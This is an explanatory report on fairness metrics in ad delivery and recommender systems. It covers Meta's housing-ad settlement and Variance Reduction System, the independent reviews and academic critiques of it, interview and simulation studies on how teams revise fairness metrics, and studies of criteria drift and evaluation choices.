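Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, had to agree on a fairness metric with the United States government, whereas LinkedIn, Google and Twitter chose their own and could replace them at any time. The case concerned advertisements for homes, mortgages and home insurance. An advertiser chooses a target audience, such as adults within 15 miles of Chicago, but the budget rarely covers everyone in it, so Meta's algorithms pick who sees the ad. In a lawsuit filed in June 2022, the Justice Department alleged that these algorithms relied partly on sex and race, so that the people who saw housing ads differed by sex and race from the target audience. The department considered this difference a violation of the Fair Housing Act.

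Both sides signed the Justice Department's *Settlement Agreement* (2022) on the day the lawsuit was filed, and the court approved it on 27 June. Meta denied wrongdoing. It paid a penalty of $115,054, the maximum at the time, and gave up a tool that helped housing advertisers find people similar to their existing customers. It also promised to build the Variance Reduction System (VRS), which would make the people who see a housing ad more closely resemble the target audience.

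The settlement did not specify how close. It gave the parties until mid-December 2022 to agree on targets. If they had not agreed, it would have lapsed at the end of the year. In the meantime, Meta had to report on its tests every month, and the two sides could discuss other formulas. They announced the targets in January 2023. One required 91.7 per cent of larger ads to stay within a certain limit. Such a precise figure probably reflects what Meta's tests had shown to be achievable, since no principle of fairness would produce it. Once the targets were set, Meta could no longer redefine the metric on its own.

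### Variance and coverage

The metric compares each group's share of an ad's impressions with its share of the eligible audience. An impression is one display of an ad, and the eligible audience is everyone who fits the advertiser's targeting and saw at least one ad of any kind on Meta's platforms in the last 30 days.

Eligible ratio = impressions of all ads shown to the group's eligible members in the last 30 days ÷ impressions of all ads shown to the whole eligible audience in that time

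Delivery ratio = impressions of this ad shown to the group ÷ all impressions of this ad

Variance = ½ × Σ |eligible ratio − delivery ratio|, summed over the groups

Variance here means the smallest share of impressions that would have to move between groups to make the two ratios match, which is different from variance in statistics.

Suppose an ad's targeting covers 1,000 women and 1,000 men. In the last 30 days, the women saw an average of 300 ads each and the men 200, so the women's eligible ratio is 300,000/500,000, or 60 per cent. The ad then gets 2,000 impressions, half of them among women. The women's share is 10 percentage points below their eligible ratio and the men's is 10 points above theirs, so the variance is ½ × (0.10 + 0.10), or 10 per cent. Moving 200 impressions from men to women would bring it to zero.

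The eligible ratio gives more weight to people who see more ads, presumably because they have more chances to see any particular one. An ad divided equally between equal numbers of women and men can therefore get less than a perfect score. The drawback of this weighting is that the target depends on past delivery. If Meta's algorithms have shown a group fewer ads of all kinds, its target share of housing ads falls too. In *Addressing Discrimination in Social Media Ad Delivery*, an explainer from the nonprofit Upturn, Ebadolahi (2025) argues that the target should not depend on past delivery.

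For race, the metric uses four groups. The table shows two ads with the same eligible ratios.

| | Eligible ratio | Delivery ratio, ad 1 | Delivery ratio, ad 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| African American | 8% | 6% | 0% |
| Hispanic | 20% | 15% | 22% |
| White | 60% | 70% | 66% |
| Other | 12% | 9% | 12% |
| Variance | | 10% | 8% |

The second ad gets the better score although no African American saw it. Variance is based on the differences between shares, so it can't rise much when a small group is excluded entirely. LinkedIn's Skew would reveal the exclusion because it divides one share by the other.

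The metric also covers only sex and estimated race, whereas the Fair Housing Act protects people on other grounds too, such as religion, disability and having children. Ebadolahi adds that the metric ignores combinations of the two, so an ad could fail to reach most Black women and still have low variance for both sex and race.

Coverage is the percentage of Meta's housing ads in a four-month period whose variance is no higher than a threshold. The settlement sets thresholds of 5 and 10 per cent, with separate targets for ads with at least 300 impressions and ads with more than 1,000. Among ads with more than 1,000 impressions, 91.7 per cent had to have a variance of at most 10 per cent by sex, and 81 per cent had to meet the same threshold by estimated race. At that threshold, an ad with a variance of 11 per cent counts the same as one with a variance of 60 per cent.

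The targets are slightly lower when the smaller ads are included, probably partly because of chance. If every impression were equally likely to go to a woman or a man, about 7 per cent of ads with 300 impressions would still exceed a variance of 5 per cent, but hardly any with 1,000 would.

### How the system adjusts bids

Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, describe how the VRS works, drawing on Meta's technical papers and official reports. Whenever a user could see an ad, Meta holds an auction among the ads that target this user. The ad with the highest total value wins:

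Total value = bid × estimated action rate + ad quality score

The estimated action rate is the predicted chance that the user will do what the advertiser wants, such as click on the ad. Advertisers usually set only a budget, and Meta bids for them. The VRS multiplies the bid by a number that makes the ad more or less likely to win.

Suppose a housing ad has a bid of 10 and a quality score of 0.1, and the strongest rival ad always has a total value of 0.5. A man has a 5 per cent chance of clicking on the housing ad, which gives it a total value of 0.6, so he sees it. A woman has a 3 per cent chance, which gives it a total value of 0.4, so she doesn't. The VRS could close this gap by raising the bid for the woman to 15, which increases the ad's value for her to 0.55, so both of them see it. It could also close the gap by lowering the bid for the man to 7, which reduces the ad's value for him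 to 0.45, so neither of them sees it.

The VRS doesn't receive the sex or race of the person in the auction. Each time an ad gains a certain number of impressions, Meta measures how its delivery differs from the eligible ratios. A machine learning model combines the latest measurement with a numerical summary of the person and predicts whether raising or lowering the bid is more likely to reduce the variance. Advertisers don't find out how the system changed their bids or what this cost them.

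When Meta launched the VRS, Roy Austin Jr, then its vice president of civil rights, wrote that the system was meant "to help advance the equitable distribution of ads" and followed more than a year of work with the Justice Department, according to TipRanks' *Meta Platforms issues update on ads fairness efforts*. He also announced that Meta would extend it to employment and credit ads, which the settlement didn't require.

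### Race estimated from surname and area

Meta takes users' sex from their profiles but doesn't record their race. To measure variance by race, it uses Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), which starts with the racial make-up of people with the same surname and adjusts it for the area where the user lives. Suppose 55 per cent of people with a user's surname are White and 45 per cent are Black, and the user's zip code is home to three times as large a share of the country's Black population as of its White population. The weights are 0.55 × 1 = 0.55 for White and 0.45 × 3 = 1.35 for Black, so the estimated chance that the user is Black is 1.35/(0.55 + 1.35), or 71 per cent.

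Meta assigns a person to the most likely group if the probability is at least 50 per cent, so it would count this person as Black. With a threshold of 80 per cent, it would not. BISG is more precise than the method used in Twitter's audit of racial bias, which relied only on the racial make-up of whole counties, but it still assigns some people to the wrong group.

These mistakes can hide differences. Suppose two groups have equal eligible ratios and an ad's impressions divide 65 to 35 between them, a variance of 15 per cent. If the estimates are wrong for a random fifth of each group, the measured shares are 59 and 41, so the measured variance is only 9 per cent and the ad passes. Real mistakes are less random. A Black person with a surname common among White people who lives in a mostly White area will usually count as White. If housing ads miss many such people, the metric won't show it.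 This weakens the metric's construct validity, because it measures fairness between estimated groups rather than actual ones.

Meta also adds random noise to the impression counts, a technique called differential privacy. Meta says it does this to stop anyone from working out the estimated race of individual users. Imana and colleagues aren't convinced, because the BISG method is public and anybody who knows a person's surname and zip code can make the same estimate. The noise also makes the system harder to check, because if an outside test disagreed with Meta's figures, Meta could attribute the difference to the noise.

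### What the independent reviewer checked

The settlement required an independent reviewer to check Meta's results every four months. Meta proposed and paid the consulting firm Guidehouse, and the Justice Department agreed to the choice. Guidehouse's *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* (October 2024) covers May to August 2024. The table also includes results from Guidehouse's two previous reviews, published in March and June.

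| Ads, group and variance threshold | Target | Sep–Dec 2023 | Jan–Apr 2024 | May–Aug 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least 300 impressions, sex, 10% | 90.2% | 93.8% | 94.2% | 93.7% |
| At least 300 impressions, sex, 5% | 78.3% | 83.8% | 84.2% | 86.3% |
| At least 300 impressions, race, 10% | 80.1% | 81.3% | 81.4% | 83.8% |
| At least 300 impressions, race, 5% | 56.8% | 58.8% | 59.5% | 64.0% |
| More than 1,000 impressions, sex, 10% | 91.7% | 94.8% | 95.5% | 95.1% |
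| More than 1,000 impressions, sex, 5% | 84.5% | 86.9% | 87.5% | 89.0% |
| More than 1,000 impressions, race, 10% | 81.0% | 82.3% | 82.9% | 85.5% |
| More than 1,000 impressions, race, 5% | 61.0% | 63.4% | 64.3% | 68.8% |

Meta exceeded every target, and Guidehouse's own calculations matched Meta's exactly. Guidehouse applied the same formula to impression counts that Meta had already added up for each ad, so the match confirms only that Meta did the last step of the arithmetic correctly.

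To check the earlier steps, Guidehouse invented ten days of data on housing ads and users and had Meta process them in the usual way. Four of the review's six observations came from this test, and the other two came from the real data.

| Observation | Why Guidehouse still confirmed that Meta had met the targets |
|---|---|
| Meta's samples of eligible users are consistent with random sampling | This supports Meta's method |
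| Coverage based on a sample can differ from coverage based on the full audience | The agreed method allows sampling, and the samples are large enough |
| Privacy noise can change coverage | It was unlikely to have raised coverage in this period |
| Coverage depends on the probability threshold for estimated race | A threshold of 50 per cent is standard practice |
| Some samples were smaller than Meta had requested | The possible effect was smaller than the margin above the targets |
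| The calculation omits some impressions, for instance if a user's sex or area is unknown | The possible effect was smaller than the margin above the targets |

Sampling slightly understated Meta's performance. In the invented data, 79.4 per cent of ads with at least 300 impressions had a variance by sex of at most 5 per cent, while Meta's samples gave 78.9 per cent.

The observation about race is more troubling because Guidehouse defended the probability threshold as customary, without comparing its possible effect with the margin by which Meta had exceeded the targets, as it did for the last two observations. A customary threshold can still misclassify many people. In late 2023, Meta had exceeded one of the race targets by only 1.2 percentage points, so even a modest effect could have mattered.

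The reviews found faults. While looking into the results on invented data in late 2023, Meta discovered that about a tenth of its samples contained fewer than three quarters of the users requested. It fixed the problem in January 2024. The next review found that Meta had left out some housing ads that also carried another label, such as credit. After Guidehouse added them, Meta still met the targets.

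However, Guidehouse couldn't check the real impressions user by user, because Meta kept each eligible audience only briefly before taking a sample. The firm also ran no ads of its own and got no information about costs. The settlement let the firm request anything necessary to verify that Meta met the targets, but didn't require it to judge whether the targets were worth meeting.

### Three objections to the metric

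Imana and colleagues, from Princeton University and the University of Southern California, examined that question. They first object that the metric counts impressions instead of people. If the eligible ratios for men and women are equal, an ad shown once to each of 100 men and 100 times to one woman has zero variance. They recommend using reach, the number of different people who see the ad. Seeing a housing ad a second time may be useful, but seeing it a hundredth time is unlikely to help anyone find a home.

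Their next objection is that coverage gives an ad with 1,000 impressions the same weight as one with a million, so Meta could meet the targets with small ads and leave the largest ones unbalanced. To estimate how much this could matter, the researchers took a sample of about 33,000 American political ads from 2024 with 1.3 billion impressions in total. The race target allows 19 per cent of the larger ads to exceed a variance of 10 per cent. If these were the largest 19 per cent of ads in the sample, they would account for 79 per cent of all impressions, compared with about 19 per cent if they were chosen at random.

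There is no evidence that Meta did this. The Justice Department stated that the VRS would operate on all housing ads, and coverage in Guidehouse's figures is higher for ads with more than 1,000 impressions than for the wider group that includes smaller ones. But the larger ads range from 1,001 impressions to many millions, so the figures can't rule out a problem with the very largest. Guidehouse received the number of impressions for every ad, so it could have settled the question by reporting what share of all impressions came from ads within the threshold.

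The researchers also object that the metric permits levelling down. Suppose groups A and B have equal eligible ratios, and an ad gets 600 impressions from A and 400 from B.

| | Group A | Group B | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 600 | 400 | 10% |
| Levelling down | 400 | 400 | 0% |
| Moving impressions | 500 | 500 | 0% |
| Levelling up | 600 | 600 | 0% |

All three changes get a perfect score, but only the last two help group B. Levelling down removes 200 of group A's chances to learn about a home, and other ads take the space. The researchers suggest requiring that the total number of impressions doesn't fall. This would rule out the second row, but it would also make the metric harder to satisfy, because an ad with a fixed budget can only keep its total if the additional impressions for group B are cheap enough.

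### The same ad with and without the system

To find out what the VRS does in practice, Imana and colleagues ran each ad twice, once with the VRS and once without. Advertisers have to label housing ads as housing and can't switch the VRS off for them, so the researchers used ads for other things and labelled one copy of each as housing, which they inferred would switch the VRS on. The six ads were for a hair product, golf, two universities, insurance and a financial product. The researchers expected the hair product ad to go mainly to Black women and the golf ad mainly to White men.

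The researchers drew their audiences from voter records in North Carolina, with 7,500 Black women, 7,500 Black men, 7,500 White women and 7,500 White men in each. Meta doesn't report the race of the people who see an ad, but it does report their region. For the race tests, the researchers picked only Black voters in some regions and only White voters in the others, so they could infer a viewer's race from the region. Each ad ran for 24 hours with a budget of $20 and got about 1,500 impressions. With six ads, separate tests for race and gender, and three audiences for each, there were 36 pairs.

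| | Without the VRS | With the VRS |
|---|---|---|
| Race tests with a variance of at most 10% | 0 of 18 | 18 of 18 |
| Average number of people reached | – | 9.8% lower |
| Average cost per 1,000 people reached | – | 12.0% higher |

The VRS thus did what the settlement required. The gender tests are less informative, because variance was already below 5 per cent without the VRS in 15 of 18 cases.

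The researchers had to estimate the eligible ratios, so they averaged the delivery of the ads that used the VRS. This is partly circular, since ads are bound to look closer to a target based on their own average. But a separate check supports the estimate, which put the target for Black users at 42 per cent. Black people made up 43 per cent of the voters whom Meta had matched to accounts.

The fall in reach and the rise in cost are largely the same finding, because spending a fixed budget on fewer people raises the cost per person. The researchers looked for levelling down in six pairs of the hair product ad. In four of them, both groups saw the ad less often with the VRS, including the group that was meant to gain. Levelling down therefore happens in practice, but six small tests of one ad are not enough to show how common it is.

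The experiment has other limits. The two copies of an ad had different audiences so that they wouldn't compete with each other, and other advertisers may have bid more for one audience than the other. The housing label might also affect delivery in ways unrelated to the VRS. And results from campaigns with a $20 budget may not hold for those with a $200,000 budget.

Imana and colleagues also tested whether the VRS works equally well for employment and credit ads, where Meta uses it voluntarily. They ran the hair product ad under each label with three audiences.

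| Label | Share of impressions from Black users |
|---|---|
| None | 60–65% |
| Employment or credit | 55–60% |
| Housing | 43–44% |

Variance stayed above 10 per cent for the employment and credit labels. Meta was not legally required to meet the housing targets for those labels, and it apparently used looser targets or none. The test was small, but the results were consistent across the three audiences.

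### Splitting the budget instead

Some rise in cost may be unavoidable in a fairness system, so to judge the VRS's design, the researchers compared it with a simple alternative, splitting the budget equally among the groups. They ran four $5 campaigns, one each for Black women, Black men, White women and White men, and one $20 VRS campaign for everyone. They again made 36 comparisons with the same six ads.

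Splitting the budget reached more Black people, more White people, more women and more men in the vast majority of comparisons. Because the total budget was the same, it also cost less per person reached. The cost of the VRS therefore results at least partly from how Meta designed it.

However, equal budgets don't guarantee equal impressions, because some groups cost more to reach. If 1,000 impressions cost $10 for one group and $5 for another, spending $5 on each buys 500 impressions for the first and 1,000 for the second. If the groups' eligible ratios were equal, the variance would be about 17 per cent. The published results cover reach and cost but not variance, so they don't show that split budgets would have met the settlement's targets. Imana and colleagues present the method as proof that better solutions exist, not as a finished replacement.

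Advertisers couldn't use the method for housing ads, because Meta doesn't let them choose a gender or target people by race. Meta would have to divide the budget on their behalf using its own estimates. This seems feasible, since Meta already offers tools that automatically divide a budget between campaigns. The method would also be easier to explain than the VRS, because advertisers could see how much money went to each group. But with four racial groups and two sexes there would already be eight budgets, and an ad with a small total budget might have too little money for each.

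### The end of the settlement

The settlement's four-year term was due to end on 27 June 2026, along with the court's oversight and Meta's duty to meet the coverage targets. It is unclear whether Meta still runs the VRS. The Justice Department's online summary of the case, last updated in January 2025, lists five reviews by Guidehouse, the latest for the period up to August 2024.

Some of the older restrictions were still in place shortly before the end date. Meta's *Special Ad Categories*, a page for developers updated in May 2026, requires advertisers to label housing ads. For these ads, they can't choose a gender, exclude a location or target an area with a radius of less than 15 miles. These rules only restrict the audience an advertiser can choose, whereas the VRS was meant to correct what Meta's algorithms do after the advertiser has chosen it.

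A similar federal settlement has also become less likely. According to the Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program, an executive order of April 2025 directed agencies to give low priority to enforcing rules against disparate impact (practices that disadvantage a group, even unintentionally). If Meta still runs the VRS without binding targets, the best available guide to its effect may be the tests with employment and credit labels, where the VRS was voluntary and made little difference.

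## Seven large technology companies: how metrics change during testing

Meta could no longer change its housing metric once it had agreed on targets with the government. Teams that choose their own metrics have more freedom, and Yan and colleagues give the most detailed account of how such teams use it. Over three weeks in 2022, they interviewed 11 people who build recommender systems at seven companies, each with more than a billion customers a year. A first version of the paper appeared in 2025, and the final version appeared at CHI 2026, a human-computer interaction conference.

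The researchers found participants through social media, direct emails and recommendations from other participants. All 11 were machine learning engineers or scientists with 3 to 12 years' experience. Each interview lasted 45 minutes to an hour and began with general questions about recent projects, so the researchers could see how central fairness was before they asked about it. Some participants were afraid of revealing company secrets, so they could choose written notes instead of a recording. The researchers then mapped the participants' workflow and sorted their remarks into themes.

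People who agree to an interview like this probably care more about fairness than their colleagues do. The researchers also didn't speak to anyone from the companies' legal, data or fairness teams, so the criticism of those teams comes only from people outside them. Yan and colleagues claim only that the problems exist, not that they are common.

### From prototype to live system

The participants described three phases of fairness work. In the prototyping phase, engineers ask the legal and data teams for access to data. Seven participants said they didn't get sensitive information such as race or gender, which rules out many group metrics. The engineers then list the biases they expect, mostly from experience with similar data, and test for them with metrics from earlier projects. "Most of the metrics we developed are intuition-based", one participant said. Few used academic definitions,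 because they would still have had to turn those definitions into formulas for their own systems.

The internal phase starts once there is a working model. Engineers check their metric results and search by hand for anything unexpected, for example by writing database queries to find abnormal cases. They repeat this for as many rounds as the schedule allows.

In the collaborative phase, online testing of the model provides data on real users' behaviour, and the company's fairness team reviews the system. Most participants said they could decide whether to act on the team's advice. After launch, they watch for reports of bias from users and other teams.

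Suppose a video site wants to treat small creators fairly. The table shows how its metric might change in the three phases while the recommendations stay the same.

| Phase | What the team learns | Metric | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prototyping | An earlier project had a suitable metric | Share of the top ten places that go to creators with under 1,000 followers | 22% |
| Internal | Some of these creators are second accounts of large studios | The same, without the studios' accounts | 15% |
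| Collaborative | Most viewers look at only three videos | The same, for the top three places | 9% |

In a typical project, participants ended up with more than five new metrics. The study doesn't report how many of these replaced older metrics and how many were added alongside existing ones. Strictly speaking, only replacing or rewriting a metric is metric drift, but adding one can have the same effect if the team stops looking at the old one.

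Participants had very little time for this work. According to the paper's first version, nine spent about 5 per cent of their working time on fairness and two spent up to 10 per cent. (The final version leaves these figures out.) In a 40-hour week, 5 per cent is two hours. Over a 13-week project, that is 26 hours, or about five hours for each new metric even if the engineer does no other fairness work. Seven participants thought more time would help but were neutral about spending it, and only two thought they should spend much more. Participants took turns being on call for model failures, but they didn't regard unfairness as that kind of emergency. The experts whom Smith and colleagues interviewed described similar pressures, which led them to settle for satisfactory metrics.

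### Why teams rewrite their metrics

Yan and colleagues' evidence for why metrics change comes from participants' descriptions of what made the work difficult. They didn't follow individual metrics from start to finish, so the link between a difficulty and a particular change to a metric is often an inference.

Metrics change partly because teams can't foresee every harm. Participants had little trouble with biases that break an established rule, such as discrimination against job candidates by race, because their companies had tools for those. They had more trouble when they had only a vague goal, such as protecting content creators. One participant said that biases "are hiding well" behind the systems, because there are so many definitions and user groups. The same platform may also need to treat job seekers in one region fairly while meeting different rules for advertisers in another,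 and a metric written for one purpose won't reveal a problem with the other.

Users can also react in ways that recorded data doesn't show. Many fairness methods promote lesser-known items, which helps the providers of those items but also shows users more unfamiliar content. *Modeling User Exploration Saturation* (2026) finds that people with short or unstable histories reach their limit for unfamiliar content sooner than people with long histories. A metric that counts only item exposure doesn't measure this effect on users. A team that discovers it would need to add a consumer metric, or at least stop promoting lesser-known items equally strongly to everyone.

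The number of groups is also a problem. One participant complained that most metrics are designed for only a few groups, and another that there was too little data on subgroups to compare them. A team may therefore merge groups or drop the smallest, and either change alters how its metric is defined.

Missing documentation makes it hard to keep a metric the same, even when a team wants to. About half the participants had trouble reusing metrics from within their own company because they could find the code and its comments but not the reasoning behind the metric. For example, a metric's code might leave out sellers with fewer than ten products. The original team may have done this because small samples are unreliable, the calculation was slow, or small sellers made the score look bad. Unless someone wrote down the reason, the next team can't know whether to keep the rule. One participant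 liked the idea of documenting fairness work but wasn't sure how much detail to include.

Finally, advice from fairness teams often comes late. One participant said the feedback sometimes referred to an earlier version of the system. By then the engineers had built their tests around other definitions, so following the advice could mean starting again. Some engineers also struggled with the fairness team's vocabulary, or agreed with its criticism but didn't know how to fix the model. But another participant praised the team for pointing out pitfalls early.

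### Revising a metric on live data

Metrics also change because of a feedback loop. Participants described a catch-22 in which standard metrics miss many biases before launch, so engineers start from experience and make further corrections once users react. But those users are reacting to the same system the engineers are trying to correct. One participant admitted that this "risks bringing in some confirmatory bias" but said that it works for now.

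An extreme example shows what can go wrong. Suppose listeners like two groups of musicians equally, but group A starts with 60 per cent of the exposure. Each group's clicks are proportional to its exposure. Each month, the model divides exposure in proportion to the square of each group's clicks in the previous month, which exaggerates differences in clicks. The team's original metric compares each group's share of exposure with an equal share. After seeing the first live data, the team concludes that A is more popular and instead compares each group's share of exposure with its share of the previous month's clicks.

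| Month | A's share of exposure | Gap by the original metric | Gap by the revised metric |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 10 points | – |
| 2 | 69% | 19 points | 9 points |
| 3 | 84% | 34 points | 14 points |
| 4 | 96% | 46 points | 13 points |
| 5 | 99.8% | 50 points | 4 points |
| 6 | 100% | 50 points | 0 points |

The revised metric gives a perfect score in month 6, when group B has almost disappeared. It shows a problem in the first few months, but a team that looked only at the trend after month 3 would think its system was becoming fairer.

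### Few studies measure fairness after retraining

Engineers who want to break a feedback loop have little evidence on what keeps a system fair. Stoecker, Bayer and Weber (2025), in *Bias Mitigation for AI-Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*, looked for methods of reducing bias that researchers had tested with repeated retraining, either in a simulation or on live users. Of 347 papers, only 24 qualified, and two of those weren't about recommenders. An earlier survey that Stoecker and colleagues cite found that 115 of 127 studies tested their methods on recorded data without updating the model.

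Of the 24 studies, 54 per cent measured only performance, such as click rates or accuracy. The table breaks down the review's classification by type of test.

| | Performance only | Fairness only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation (14 studies) | 6 | 3 | 5 |
| Live A/B test (7 studies) | 6 | 1 | 0 |
| Simulation and live test (3 studies) | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| All 24 studies | 13 (54%) | 4 (17%) | 7 (29%) |

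Only three of the ten studies with a live test measured fairness. Even that count may overstate the evidence on fairness between groups, because the most common fairness metric in the review, the Gini index, doesn't compare groups. The review searched only a few databases and may have missed relevant work. Still, 17 of the 24 studies had at least one author from industry, so the gap isn't due only to academics lacking access to live systems.

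The length of a test can also change how much fairness seems to harm a platform. *Recommender Systems as Control Systems* notes that enforcing fairness at every step may noticeably reduce engagement in the short term, but could help a platform later by keeping creators from leaving. A team that measures engagement for two weeks would see the drop but not the later benefit.

### What simulations show about fairness over time

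Simulations let researchers follow a metric through years of retraining without experimenting on real people. They show why a reasonable metric may stop being useful, but not how teams rewrite metrics, because the metrics' definitions stay fixed.

In *Long-term Dynamics of Fairness Intervention in Connection Recommender Systems*, Akpinar, Nandy and colleagues (2022), most of whom worked at LinkedIn, simulated a social network that suggests new contacts, much like LinkedIn's People You May Know. The network had 1,000 members, 65 per cent of them in a majority group, and the simulation ran for 2,500 steps. They tested two fairness rules. One gave both groups the same average exposure in the suggestions. The other gave both groups the same average chance of gaining a connection, taking into account how likely a suggestion was to lead to one.

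Both rules looked fair in aggregate, yet the gap between the groups' average network sizes kept growing. One reason may be that the rules cover only how often a member appears in other people's lists. Members also make connections through the lists they receive, and in the simulation those with larger networks received lists more often. On average, someone with 100 connections received one every 333 steps, and someone with 50 received one every 500. To notice the growing gap, a team would have to change its metric to measure network size instead of exposure.

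Comparing two versions at one moment can also hide a decline in both. Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues (2026), in *The Diversity Paradox revisited*, simulated two years of shopping on Amazon and listening on the music site Last.fm, retraining eight recommenders every month. They varied how often users followed the recommendations. After two years, users who followed them more often generally had more varied consumption, especially on Last.fm. But with this rate held constant, individual consumption became less varied over time with every recommender. Purchases on Amazon also often became more concentrated on popular products. With one recommender, the Gini index across products was 0.71 if users ignored the recommendations and 0.95 if they always followed them.

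Barlacchi and colleagues measured diversity rather than fairness between groups, but a fairness metric can have the same problem. Suppose the gap between two groups of sellers grows from 10 to 20 points in a year under the old version of a system, and from 6 to 16 points under the new one. An A/B test at any time during the year would show a 4-point improvement, although the worse-off group falls 10 points further behind under both versions.

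Some metrics also change simply because the data grows. *On the Sustainability of Fairness and Bias Interventions in Recommender Systems* (Holzleitner, Leitner and Jannach, 2026) simulates 50 rounds in which every user picks and rates one recommended item and the model retrains. One metric, the average number of ratings of the recommended items, is meant to reveal a bias towards popular items. In the data from the review site Epinions, about 8,500 users rate about 8,500 items, so the average item gains one rating per round. Even with random recommendations, the metric would rise from about 35 to 85 in 50 rounds, and a team with a fixed limit of 60 would get a false alarm after about 25 rounds. The researchers therefore compare their results with the growth expected from random recommendations. The real recommenders' scores rose much faster, which showed that they did favour popular items.

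Two metrics for the same problem may also disagree. iALS, one of the most accurate recommenders in the study, scored well on average popularity because it avoided the biggest hits. But on the two main datasets it also almost never recommended the least popular items. A team that wanted to help newcomers could start with average popularity, conclude that iALS was a good choice, and find out only later that the metric didn't show whether newcomers were being recommended.

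Metrics for country and popularity can conflict in a similar way. *Oh, Behave!* (Lesota, Geiger and colleagues, 2024) simulated feedback loops in music recommendation and found that most models reduced the share of local artists. Listeners from less represented countries, such as Finland, were most affected in the long term. The model that best matched listeners' taste for popular or obscure music was the worst at matching their taste for music from particular countries. Lesota and colleagues also found that a model can preserve the average share of local music without suiting individual listeners. For example, if one person listens to 80 per cent local music and another to none, giving both 40 per cent keeps the average the same but suits neither.

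Results are mixed on whether fairness methods keep working over time. Holzleitner and colleagues tested two re-ranking methods that move less popular items up the list, one of which tries to match the mix of popular and unpopular items in each user's history. On a film dataset with many ratings per user, the methods reduced popularity bias through all 50 rounds, but only when set to 0.6 or 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1. On the sparser Epinions data, the effect was often small. With one recommender, the gap between popular and unpopular items grew over time, measured by how many of the suitable items in each group it recommended.

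All these results depend on how the researchers model people. In Holzleitner and colleagues' model, users pick at random from a list of 30, so the top item has no advantage. Real users favour the top of a list, which could make the feedback loop stronger. A company could replace such assumptions with patterns from its own logs, but those logs would also reflect its past recommendations.

### Proposed remedies

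Yan and colleagues propose several changes to how companies work, but they didn't test any of them in the study. The table shows what other support there is.

| Remedy | Problem it addresses | Support |
|---|---|---|
| A standard template for documenting fairness definitions | Nobody knows what an old metric means | Participants' complaints |
| A tracker for fairness problems, like those for software bugs | Teams lose sight of problems and versions | None from the interviews |
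| Involving the fairness team from the start | Advice comes too late | One participant's suggestion |
| Written procedures for trade-offs between groups | Engineers decide case by case | One participant missed having them |
| Better methods for several aims and many groups | Existing metrics assume a few groups | Tests on recorded data and in simulations |
| Shared vocabulary and fairness roles in technical teams | Engineers and fairness experts misunderstand each other | Participants' complaints |

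*The Order of Recommendation Matters* (2025), a simulation of fairness to content creators, gives some indirect support for early involvement. In its model, a platform that relies on misleading popularity for long enough can reach a state where no recommender can make attention fairer, so any correction has to come before that. This supports fixing the recommender early, but the simulation can't show that earlier meetings with a fairness team would lead to better fixes. Such meetings also can't remove the need for later changes, since some problems appear only when people use the system.

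Several participants wanted fairness rules as clear as their legal teams' rules about what data they can't use. Yan and colleagues doubt that this is fully possible. A ban on using race is easy to follow, but a rule to "treat small creators fairly" doesn't specify the groups, outcome or target. Some participants said general checklists had helped them think through their decisions, and one reported feeling more confident as a result, but this doesn't show that the decisions were better.

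Documentation is probably the easiest remedy to test. A company could give the template to half its teams, then ask new engineers a year later to recalculate an old score and explain each choice behind it. If engineers on the teams with the template did no better, the company could drop it. The main obstacle is time, because engineers would have to fill in the template during the roughly two hours a week that most of them spend on fairness.

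## When a changed metric is a correction and when it hides unfairness

The engineers Yan and colleagues interviewed wrote more than five new metrics in a typical project, and LinkedIn moved from comparing shares of a list to comparing outcomes. Such changes can correct a poor metric, but they can also make an unfair system look fair. The research on recommenders doesn't show how often each happens. Two studies outside recommendation examine the problem more directly, one on people grading a language model's answers and the other on predicting who has public health insurance.

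### Criteria drift

In *Who Validates the Validators?*, Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) asked nine people who build products with language models to decide what counts as a good answer. A language model had to pick up to three well-known names from each of 100 tweets and describe each name in a sentence. Participants graded its answers as good or bad and set criteria, such as a ban on hashtags, which a tool turned into automatic checks. They had up to 40 minutes and thought aloud as they worked.

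Participants needed criteria to grade the answers, but they changed those criteria as a result of grading, which the researchers call criteria drift. Five of the nine wanted to add criteria after seeing new kinds of bad answers, and the same five reinterpreted criteria they already had. For example, two participants first required every extracted name to be a proper noun, then relaxed this to most names after seeing the model's output. One of them also twice marked down an answer they didn't consider bad, just to stay consistent with earlier grades.

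Shankar and colleagues compare changing criteria during testing to the way teachers adjust their marking scheme as they see more students' work. They doubt that the criteria would have settled with more time, but the study can't show this because the sessions lasted only about an hour and nobody used the checks in a real product.

In a later study, *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs*, Szymanski, Gebreegziabher and colleagues (2026) examined whether such changes are learning or overfitting (fitting a rule so closely to the examples at hand that it works badly on new ones). Ten experts, ten lay users and five language models each wrote criteria for answers about nutrition or algebra after reading only the question, then revised or added to their criteria after seeing three answers.

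Some of the changes look like learning, such as when a dietitian added a rule against two potentially harmful diets after an answer recommended them. Others could be overfitting, because experts, lay users and models all wrote criteria that described what was already in the answers, such as a bulleted list. The dietitians wrote no criteria about clear wording beforehand, but an average of 4.2 afterwards. Clear wording is useful to patients, so this isn't necessarily a mistake. The researchers leave the question open, and they didn't test which criteria led to better grading. They recommend that experts set criteria before seeing any answers and, if the budget allows, return later to look for errors and omissions.

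### One model, 28 evaluations

The health insurance study, *One Model Many Scores* (Simson, Pfisterer and Kern, 2024), shows how much a fairness score can change when only the evaluation changes. It used US census data on people under 65 with incomes below $30,000. Its method, multiverse analysis, comes from psychology and repeats an analysis with every combination of choices the analyst could have made.

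The researchers built 61,440 models by varying nine choices, such as which algorithm to use and whether to include race. They then evaluated each model in 28 ways, which gave 1,720,320 fairness scores. Each evaluation compared either all nine racial categories or just two groups, white people and everyone else. It also either kept or left out small groups, and used either all the test data or one of six subsets, such as Los Angeles (2 × 2 × 7 = 28).

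The score was the equalised odds difference, which is the larger of two gaps between groups: the gap in the share of insured people the model correctly identifies, and the gap in the share of uninsured people it wrongly labels as insured. A score of 0 means no gap, and 1 is the largest possible.

For 94.5 per cent of the models, the highest and lowest scores were at least 0.9 apart. For 5.8 per cent, the scores ranged from 0 to 1. One model scored 0.638 when the researchers compared all the racial categories on all the data, but a different evaluation of the same predictions could give it a perfect 0.

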